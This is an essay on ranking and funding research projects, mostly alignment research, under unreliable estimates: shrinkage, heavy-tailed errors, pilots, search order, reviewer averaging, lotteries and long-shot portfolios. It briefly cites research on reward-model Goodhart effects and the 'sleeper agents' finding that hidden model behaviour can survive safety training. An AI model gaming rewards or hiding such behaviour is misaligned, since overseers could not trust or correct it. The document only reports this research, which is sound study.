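When a project's resource use is uncertain, a funder should divide its expected value by its expected resource use, not average the possible ratios. Suppose project B would produce 20 units of value and is equally likely to need 500 or 2,000 GPU-hours. Its value per 1,000 GPU-hours is then either 40 or 10, which averages 25. But a laboratory that ran many such projects would use an average of 1,250 GPU-hours on each, so it would get only 16 units of value per 1,000 GPU-hours.

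### When shrinkage changes the order

Shrinking every estimate by the same proportion leaves the order unchanged, but it can change a choice between a project on the list and an option outside it. A funder with a safe alternative known to be 10 times as good as the typical project would pass it up for a project that looks 27 times as good, but should choose the alternative if that project is really 4.1 times as good.

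The ranking itself can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose 10 of the 20 projects extend earlier work, with a combined error of 0.3, and the other 10 are novel, with an error of 0.8. Both groups have the same mean and spread of true value.

| Best-looking project in each group | How good it looks | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Extensions of earlier work | 7.9 times typical | 4.6 times |
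| Novel projects | 28 times | 2.6 times |

An unadjusted ranking would usually put a novel project first, although the best-looking extension is typically better. The novel project's greater chance of being exceptional raises its expected value, but not above the extension's. Given the estimates for the two projects, the expected value is 4.1 times typical for the novel project and 5.4 times typical for the extension.

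The true values of novel projects may also vary more, so this isn't a general case against them. If their true values had a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the best-looking novel project would be 7.4 times as good as the typical project and would beat the best extension. A funder who heavily shrinks the estimates for novel proposals because they are hard to estimate well should check whether novel projects also include more of the big successes.

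Estimation error may distort rankings most when comparing very different areas. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites work by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu on cases where extreme performance indicates unreliability. The commenter worries that this applies to charitable causes, because people are much less certain about the value of AI safety research than about the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash.

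### How much of the possible gain a ranking captures

The 20-project example follows a general rule. If *c* is the average height of the top draw in standard deviations (1.87 for 20 projects), the top estimate is *c*√(τ² + σ²) above the mean. Shrinking it gives the winner's true advantage:

*c*√(τ² + σ²) × τ² / (τ² + σ²) = *c*τ × *r*

where *r* = τ / √(τ² + σ²) is the correlation between the estimates and the true values. Perfect knowledge would give an advantage of *c*τ. The ranking therefore captures a share *r* of the possible gain, however many candidates there are.

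Bansal and colleagues use the same rule to interpret their forecasts of machine learning experiments. Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 gives a correlation of 0.7, so the idea it ranks highest should achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain over the average idea. For Kimi K3, with an R² of 0.13, the figure should be 36%. If Opus 5.5's R² fell to 0.32 on ideas that were all sincere attempts to improve the score, its top-ranked idea would still achieve 57% of the best idea's gain.

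The share of the possible gain that a funder captures is proportional to the correlation between forecasts and results, which is the square root of R², so weak forecasts look more useful than their R² suggests. A funder could capture more by averaging several people's forecasts. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiments, averaging everyone's forecasts nearly doubled the correlation with the results, which would nearly double the share captured.

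The rule applies on the scale where the values follow a bell curve, which for the 20 projects is the logarithmic scale. On that scale, the ranking captures 65% of the possible gain. In ordinary units, the gain from picking the top-ranked project over a typical one is 3.1 times the typical project's value, out of a possible 7.6, or only 40%. A funder loses more from bad estimates when the true values differ more widely.

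### Errors too large for a bell curve

The calculations so far assume that errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. In the example, a value estimate more than 100 times too high would be a four-standard-deviation error and would happen about once in 30,000 estimates. Large errors are probably more common than that in practice, because someone can enter thousands as millions or, like the student with the career calculator, use a probability 33 times too low.

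Suppose that one in 20 estimates also contains a slip that inflates it by a factor of 1,000. A list of 20 projects would then have a 64% chance of including at least one such slip, and a project with a slip would nearly always rank first, regardless of its true value. The top-ranked project would be only about twice as good as the typical project, rather than 4.1 times as good.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) contains a proof of a more extreme result. The paper is about training language models on imperfect reward scores, but the mathematics applies to any estimate made up of a true value plus an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, then

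E[true value | estimate ≥ *t*] → E[true value]

as the threshold *t* rises. Projects with extremely high estimates are then no better on average than projects in general. An enormous estimate is much more likely to come from one huge error than from an exceptionally good project, so choosing the top estimate can add almost nothing.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) compares how different kinds of error affect the correlation between a measure and the real goal as someone selects for higher values of the measure. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation falls towards zero very slowly. If they follow a power law, where extreme values are far more common, it can become negative.

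These results describe what happens as selection becomes extreme, and a funder with 20 proposals is far from that limit. They also depend on errors having the heavier tail. If extreme true values are much more common than extreme errors, the same theorem implies that a very high estimate usually belongs to a very good project. Alignment research could be like this. Many of the researchers who compared nine AI safety grants for Sempere thought that one grant accounted for most of the total value, though their estimates could have been wrong too. A funder usually can't tell which tail is heavier, so it makes sense to check any estimate that stands far above the rest for mistakes before deciding how much to shrink it.

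### Errors that all the projects share

An error that affects every project equally, such as every applicant stating twice their true chance of success, does not change the ranking. If half of the error variance in the 20-project example were shared in this way, the funder would pick a project 5.3 times as good as the typical one instead of 4.1 times, because only the other half of the error could put projects in the wrong order.

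A shared error still matters when the funder compares the list with something else, such as a list of biosecurity projects or the option of saving the money. It also matters when only some projects on the list share it. If a funder overrates interpretability in general, all the interpretability projects move up the ranking together, so funding the top five instead of the top one offers little protection. Shrinking each project's estimate towards its group's average wouldn't help either, because that average is also too high.

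### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, applied shrinkage to charity in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He objected to ranking charities by formulas built on guesses without favoring well-grounded estimates over rough ones. He argued that someone who did this would let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit if a wild guess suggested that giving the $1,000 to medical research could save two lives. He also argued that charities would have no reason to reveal details that might lower their estimates.

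One of his examples compares a restaurant that averages 5 stars from three reviews with one that averages 4.75 stars from 200. The website BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average score of 3.66. Scoring the restaurants the same way would give the first 3.97 and the second 4.70.

For charities, Karnofsky used a formula that Dario Amodei worked out for him. It averages the estimate with a prior expectation, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, which is equivalent to shrinkage. Suppose the value of a person's actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates the value of a new action at 10. The adjusted estimate is 5 if the error has a standard deviation of 1, but about 0.1 if the error has a standard deviation of 10.

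More generally, if the claimed value is X and the error's standard deviation is also X, the adjusted estimate is

X / (X² + 1)

Larger claims are therefore worth less once X is above 1. Karnofsky used this to answer *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger threatens vast harm unless someone hands over a few dollars. Assuming a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless, a common response, still leaves an expected value of 0.0001X, which the stranger can make as large as he likes by raising X.

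This result depends heavily on the assumption that the error grows in proportion to the claim. In the 20-project example, every estimate has the same error on the logarithmic scale, and a higher estimate always means a higher expected value. Karnofsky's formula describes a stranger's wild claim well, but probably not two careful proposals whose estimates differ by a factor of five.

Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of the charity Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that people should adjust their estimates. He compared it to expecting someone who scores 150 on one IQ test to score lower on a second. But he thought Karnofsky had blurred the difference between maximising expected value and calculating it badly, since a correct calculation already includes the prior. He also argued that normal and log-normal distributions are the wrong priors for cases like Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky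 replied that most of his argument didn't depend on those distributions.

Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much depends on the assumed spread of true values. He started from an estimate of $100 per life saved for charities treating a parasitic disease and assumed this was among the best 5% of results. If the middle 95% of such charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the typical one would save a life for about $4,500. If they differed by a factor of ten, that cost would be $260. People who disagree about the spread will disagree about how far to shrink an estimate, even if they accept the same formula.

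Karnofsky concluded that people can rarely calculate these adjustments explicitly, and that stating an intuition openly is often better than using a rough formula that leaves out most of what they know. Amodei mostly agreed. He accepted expected value as a goal but thought explicit numbers were dangerously seductive, because the caveats seem to disappear once the numbers are on the page. He intended his mathematics to show that unadjusted estimates are misleading, not to produce precise adjusted ones.

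A commenter, Jonah S., gave the best argument on the other side. He argued that if the true values of charities differ by many orders of magnitude, finding the right order of magnitude matters most, and intuition is often insensitive to such differences. He favoured combining calculation with intuition, and listed ways to improve rough calculations, such as practising forecasts and checking their accuracy.

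Karnofsky was also right to criticise arbitrary discounts, such as multiplying a suspiciously high estimate by 10%. The correct discount depends on how unreliable the estimate is and how far it is from the average, but a uniform 90% cut treats a careful estimate and a wild guess alike. His advice to trust conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis is sound because independent errors partly cancel. In a later post, GiveWell likewise recommends examining a charity from different angles.

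The optimizer's curse also affects intuitive choices. A grantmaker who picks her favourite of 20 proposals by instinct tends to pick one that her instinct overrates. Without a written numerical estimate to compare with the outcome, she can't learn how far to shrink her estimate of her next favourite.

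## How should projects be chosen when the estimates are unreliable?

Shrinking a set of equally noisy estimates changes how much a funder should expect from the top project, but not which project ranks first. To choose better, the funder has to learn more before committing or use a method that depends less on the exact numbers.

### Pilots and staged funding

Trying a small part of a project first is the most direct way to correct a mistaken estimate of its chance of success. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, advises researchers to start with whatever will reveal failure fastest. Suppose a project has two steps that both have to work. One takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of working, and the other takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. A researcher who starts with the long step and stops if it fails will spend 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 13.8 hours on average. Starting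 with the short step takes an average of 2 + 0.65 × 12 = 9.8 hours. The chance that both steps work is 58.5% in either order.

If a step reveals failure only at its end, the best order is by chance of failure divided by time, which here is 17.5% per hour for the short step and 0.8% for the long one. Steinhardt thinks this approach becomes intractable with more than two steps because there are so many possible orders. In fact, the same ratio gives the best order for any number of independent steps. He prefers a rule that assumes a step can fail at any moment while the researcher is working on it:

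failure rate = ln(1/*p*) / *T*

where *p* is the step's chance of working and *T* is the time it takes. The two rules usually agree, and where they don't, the choice is normally close.

Often the riskiest step can't come first because it depends on earlier ones, as when a model has to be trained on a dataset that doesn't exist yet. Steinhardt suggests getting information about such a step without completing it. A researcher can inspect a few thousand examples before preparing the whole dataset, or replace a difficult component with a version that has access to the test answers. If the system still fails, building the real component is probably a waste of time. Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before he adopted this approach, and then finished a project every four months on average, though he had made other changes too.

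A funder can do the same by paying in stages. Suppose a pilot uses 200 of project A's 2,000 GPU-hours. It passes 90% of the time if the method will work and 30% of the time if it won't, and the funder pays for the other 1,800 hours only after a pass. The pilot passes 48% of the time overall, so the project uses 1,064 GPU-hours on average. Its expected value falls from 35 to 28.5, because the pilot stops some projects that would have worked or failed informatively. But the value per 1,000 GPU-hours rises from 17.5 to 26.8. The pilot also reduces the compute used when the funder is overconfident. If project A's chance of success is really 10% instead of 30%, the staged version uses about 850 GPU-hours on average, not 2,000.

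The main drawback of pilots is that they reject some good ideas. Steinhardt warns that a failed experiment may have tested only 0.1% of the possible ways to carry out an idea, so he always asks why it failed. Pilots on small models are especially likely to reject alignment methods that only work on more capable models. Funding projects in stages can also deter applicants, since few people will leave a job for a grant that might end after a month.

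In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez (2024) describes a similar routine from his work at Anthropic. He often tries an idea for a day or two, writes up the results and the motivation, and asks colleagues for comments before deciding whether to continue. He also recommends a half-hour conversation with any group doing similar work. This is a quick way to better estimate whether someone else would do the project anyway.

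Perez thinks quick experiments are less useful for conceptual work, where researchers are unsure which question is worth asking, and for junior researchers without a mentor. One researcher on the "sleeper agents" paper, which found that safety training can fail to remove hidden behaviour, spent a week just thinking about which failures to demonstrate before the team chose what to build. A commenter thought other researchers shouldn't copy how Perez chooses projects. Perez replied that part of the disagreement was about whether alignment is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. If it is short of ideas, a researcher who quickly tests whatever is at hand may only be picking the best of a poor set of ideas.

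*How (not) to choose a research project* tells new alignment researchers to get a fast feedback loop and not to avoid the hard problem. These goals can conflict because the hardest parts of alignment tend to have the slowest feedback. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (2023), based on a conversation with the researcher Dane Sherburn, suggests that before running an experiment, researchers imagine each possible result and ask whether any of them would change their minds.

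### Which approach to try first

Sometimes several projects are alternative ways to solve the same problem. Suppose a laboratory will use only one monitoring method, but it can develop two candidates, one after the other, at a cost of 4 units each. The long shot has a 10% chance of producing a method worth 100 units, and the safe candidate has an 80% chance of producing one worth 30. After subtracting the cost, the long shot has an expected value of 6 and the safe candidate 20. Starting with the long shot is still slightly better, despite its lower expected value.

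Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, works out the best order for problems like this. He gives each project an index, which is the value that a result already in hand would need to have for the project to just break even. If the laboratory already has a result worth *z*, a success worth V improves on it by V − *z*. With a chance of success *p* and a cost *c*, the project breaks even when *p*(V − *z*) = *c*, so

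*z* = V − *c*/*p*

The laboratory should try the project with the highest index first, and stop once its best result is worth more than every remaining index. The long shot's index is 100 − 4/0.1 = 60, and the safe candidate's is 30 − 4/0.8 = 25.

If the laboratory starts with the long shot, it goes on to the safe candidate only after a failure:

−4 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 24

If it starts with the safe candidate and succeeds, it has a result worth 30, but going on to the long shot is still worthwhile because that raises the expected value to −4 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 30 = 33. The total is then

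−4 + 0.8 × 33 + 0.2 × 6 = 23.6

Both orders lead to the same final method. A laboratory that starts with the safe candidate always runs both projects, but if it starts with the long shot, it skips the second project one time in ten. The only difference between the orders is this saving, which is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 units on average.

This is a gain of less than 2%, and in Weitzman's own example of two industrial technologies, the better order gains less than 1%. The order often matters much less than which projects are on the list. If the laboratory could afford only one of the two, it should choose the safe candidate. Weitzman points out that his rule doesn't show which projects to pick when they can't all be pursued.

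The rule corrects the mistake of ordering projects by expected value, but it still depends on good estimates. If the long shot's chance of success were below about 5%, the safe candidate should go first. Choosing the wrong order would lose little here, though. If the true chance were 4%, starting with the long shot would yield 19.2 units instead of 20.

Most alignment funders have a different problem, because the results of their projects add up. A better way of training honest models is still worth funding after another project has produced a better monitor. If the results of the two projects in the example added up, they would be worth 6 + 20 = 26 units in either order, and a funder with a limited budget should go back to ranking projects by value per unit of resource. Weitzman also notes that the rule can fail when people can use a result while the search continues. A laboratory that needs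 some monitoring now may do better to start with the safe candidate.

### Averaging, discussion and records

Averaging several people's estimates reduces the errors they don't share. The table uses the earlier example of 20 projects, where the best project was 8.6 times as good as the typical one. It shows how good the top-ranked project would be if a funder averaged more estimates of each project. In the last column, all the raters share half of the error variance in each project's estimate, perhaps because they all read the same misleading proposal.

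| Raters per project | Independent errors | Half of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 times typical | 4.1 times typical |
| 2 | 5.3 times | 4.5 times |
| 4 | 6.4 times | 4.9 times |
| 10 | 7.5 times | 5.1 times |

Extra raters quickly become less useful, especially when they make the same mistakes. Two raters with independent errors are better than ten whose errors are half shared, so a funder should look for raters with different backgrounds and sources of information before adding more of them. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a study of 280 grant applications in which the average of the reviewers' scores predicted the funding board's decision much better than a single reviewer's score did, with no material gain beyond four reviewers.

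Some funders worry that averaging reviewers' scores screens out unusual ideas. In one of its programmes, the Danish foundation Villum Fonden lets each reviewer guarantee funding for one proposal, whatever the others think. This is often called a *golden ticket*. Wang tested the reasoning behind it on 10,625 submissions that the ICLR conference had rejected. He ranked them by several rules and used each rule to fill the same number of hypothetical extra places (10% of the number accepted). He then compared the later citations of each rule's picks with those of a random draw.

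The rejected papers with the highest average scores ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than the random draw. Papers with one reviewer far above the rest, after adjusting for the average score, did no better than the draw (−1.1 points, interval −3.6 to 1.0). This suggests that a lone reviewer's enthusiasm is mostly noise. But Wang could find citations for only 70% of the papers, and average citations can't show whether lone supporters are better at spotting rare breakthroughs. Reviewers with only one ticket might also use it for reasons their scores don't reflect.

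Discussion among reviewers can correct a factual mistake that averaging would only dilute, but it can also spread one person's mistake to everyone else. Wang cites a comparison of two panels that scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. In TASTE, discussion raised agreement only when researchers were strongly confident. A funder can reduce the risk of spreading mistakes by collecting everyone's scores before the meeting, letting people revise them afterwards, and keeping both sets. This takes more of the reviewers' time, but it lets the funder eventually check which set was more accurate.

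When everyone is too optimistic, averaging and discussion won't fix the estimates, but a funder can start from a *reference class*, a group of similar past projects whose outcomes are known. Suppose an applicant gives a project a 60% chance of producing a method that another team will use, and 6 of the funder's last 40 comparable projects did so. The funder should start from 15% and raise that estimate only for specific evidence that this project is better than those were. With only 40 projects, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. The estimate also depends on which class the funder chooses, since the same project might look promising among interpretability projects and poor among first projects by new teams.

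The funder can only build such classes by recording forecasts and scoring them later. An individual researcher may need decades to find out whether she is overconfident, but a programme the size of UK AISI's can find out from one round. If its staff gave 60 projects a 70% chance of success each, they should expect about 42 successes. If only 30 succeeded, that would be strong evidence of overconfidence, provided the projects didn't all fail for the same reason. The forecasts need clear definitions of success, and someone other than the forecaster should score them. Keeping this record takes little work, but it can't improve any decisions until the first projects have finished.

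### Tiers and lotteries

Many proposals will still be too close to rank. In the 20-project example, a project that looks twice as good as another is actually better only 59% of the time. If it looks ten times as good, this rises to 78%. Reviewers' decisions are similarly unstable. Wang cites an Australian study in which 59% of the 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out on funding with a different set of reviewers.

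A funder can sort proposals into a few broad tiers, fund the top one and reject the bottom one. It then has to choose within the middle tier some other way, such as by picking the projects it would learn the most from or by drawing lots. Tiers prevent long arguments over differences that mean very little, but they also throw away some information. If choosing the higher estimate would pick the better of two projects 59% of the time, tossing a coin instead lowers that to 50%.

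The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main research funder, has a method for deciding which proposals are too close to call. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, model each score as the sum of the overall average, the proposal's quality, the assessor's usual strictness and random noise. From this, they calculate the chance that each proposal is better than each of the others. A proposal's *expected rank* is

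expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all its rivals, of the chance that the rival is better

A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of each rival's probability of being better. If it has two rivals, with 10% and 40% chances of being better, its expected rank is 1.5. The provisional funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal the budget would cover. Each proposal has an interval with a 50% chance of containing its true rank, and proposals whose intervals include the line can go into a lottery.

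Heyard and colleagues applied this method to 79 fellowship applications from February 2020 that five panels had already placed in the middle group, between clear acceptance and clear rejection. Three panels would not have needed a lottery. The medicine panel and the science and engineering panel would each have drawn two winners from four proposals, so chance would have decided only four of the 32 fellowships. That number is small partly because the SNSF chose a narrow interval to keep the lotteries small, which Heyard and colleagues describe as a political choice. A 90% interval would have put more proposals into the draw.

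In a simulation with 50 proposals and ten assessors, the model's ranking was only slightly better than a simple average. It reduced the average squared error in a proposal's rank from 4.3 to 3.7, so the typical error fell from about 2.1 places to 1.9. Correcting for strict and lenient assessors helps most when different people score different proposals, but in this simulation most assessors scored nearly all the proposals.

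Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that a funder who trusts a complete probability model like the SNSF's can't raise the expected quality of its choices by drawing lots. A lottery's expected quality is an average over the sets of projects it might select, and at least one of those sets must be as good as the average. The funder could choose that set instead, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to randomise.

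The argument for a lottery is stronger when the funder can't put probabilities on its errors and has only a range for each proposal's quality. Suppose it can fund one of two proposals whose ranges overlap. Whichever it picks, the other might be better, so its worst-case chance of picking the better one is zero, while a coin toss raises that chance to 50%. Goldberg and colleagues' method, MERIT, extends this idea to thousands of proposals by setting each one's probability of funding to get the best guaranteed result. MERIT also never funds a proposal while rejecting one whose whole range is higher, which can happen in the simplest and most common type of lottery, an equal draw among all proposals above a threshold.

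In simulations based on the SNSF's type of model, MERIT selected about as many of the truly best proposals as ranking by model-adjusted scores did. MERIT was designed to do well in the worst case, and there it did better than the SNSF's rule on every dataset, by 19 percentage points on one of them. With the SNSF's own intervals for 353 project grants, MERIT would have entered only 3.4% of the proposals in a lottery. When Goldberg and colleagues used intervals that covered every score a missing reviewer might have given, the figure was 26.9%. The size of the lottery therefore depends heavily on how the funder sets the intervals, which is a judgement.

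Lotteries can also lower some proposals' chances when a funder awards more grants, which applicants might reasonably resent. When Goldberg and colleagues reran the SNSF's rule on the project grants, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%. A larger budget moves the funding line down, so a proposal that was competing with a few rivals for a few places can end up competing with many more. MERIT has the same flaw, and Goldberg and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid it and still give the best worst-case guarantee. MERIT also assumes that every proposal asks for the same amount, so a funder would have to change it to get the most value per GPU-hour.

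Wang's results show that drawing lots too widely means choosing weaker projects, since even among rejected papers the average score was a better guide than chance. A narrow lottery should do much less harm, and it also lets the funder measure the effect of its grants. Suppose a funder with 60 grants and a shortlist of 101 picks 45 projects by score and draws the other 15 from the next 30. The 15 teams that miss out in the draw are a fair comparison group for the 15 that win, and following both would show how much difference the grants made.

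### Funding long shots

If a few projects produce most of the value, a funder who picks only likely successes may miss nearly all of it. Suppose a safe grant has an 80% chance of producing 15 units of value, and an equally expensive long shot has a 5% chance of producing 400. The long shot has the higher expected value, 20 units compared with 12, even though 19 out of 20 such grants will typically fail. Accepting many failures for a few large successes is often called *hits-based* funding.

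Funding long shots responds to reviewers' tendency to mark down a proposal because it will probably fail, even when a success would be worth far more. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from other fields. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of structural-biology laboratories, estimates that their output and citations would have been substantially lower if they had not explored uncertain projects. Wang says that the clearest evidence of a funding rule producing more exceptional work comes from a life-sciences scheme that tolerated failure over a long period. At ARPA-E, a US energy research agency, programme directors can overrule reviewers. They favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about, with no significant loss in short-term performance. Neither the life-sciences scheme nor ARPA-E shows that funders can tell in advance which long shots will succeed.

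A portfolio of long shots needs to be large. If 20 independent grants each have a 5% chance of success, there is a 36% chance that none will succeed. With 60 grants, that falls to 5%. The grants also need to be independent. If they all rely on future systems resembling today's language models, they could all fail because that assumption is wrong.

The most serious objection is that this reasoning can justify any choice. A funder can defend almost any proposal by claiming a large enough payoff, and can explain away any number of failures by saying that most long shots fail. For a small funder, the objection is largely correct. If its long shots had a 1% chance of success instead of 5%, each would be worth only 4 units, much less than a safe grant. But twenty failures in a row would be only 2.3 times as likely at 1% as at 5%. After those failures, someone who had initially considered the two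 rates equally likely would still see a 30% chance that the funder was choosing well.

Milestones can show much sooner whether a funder is choosing long shots well. Suppose that half of the good long shots would pass a demanding first test within a year, but only a tenth of the poor ones would. A funder with twenty grants would then expect about ten passes if it was choosing well and two if it wasn't, a difference that would be hard to miss. The funder should set the test itself and write down the expected pass rate before making the grants. This works only if passing the test is evidence that the large payoff is possible. Such a test may be very hard to devise for some projects, such as a theory of agency, and the funder then has to rely mostly on the judgement of the people who proposed the project.
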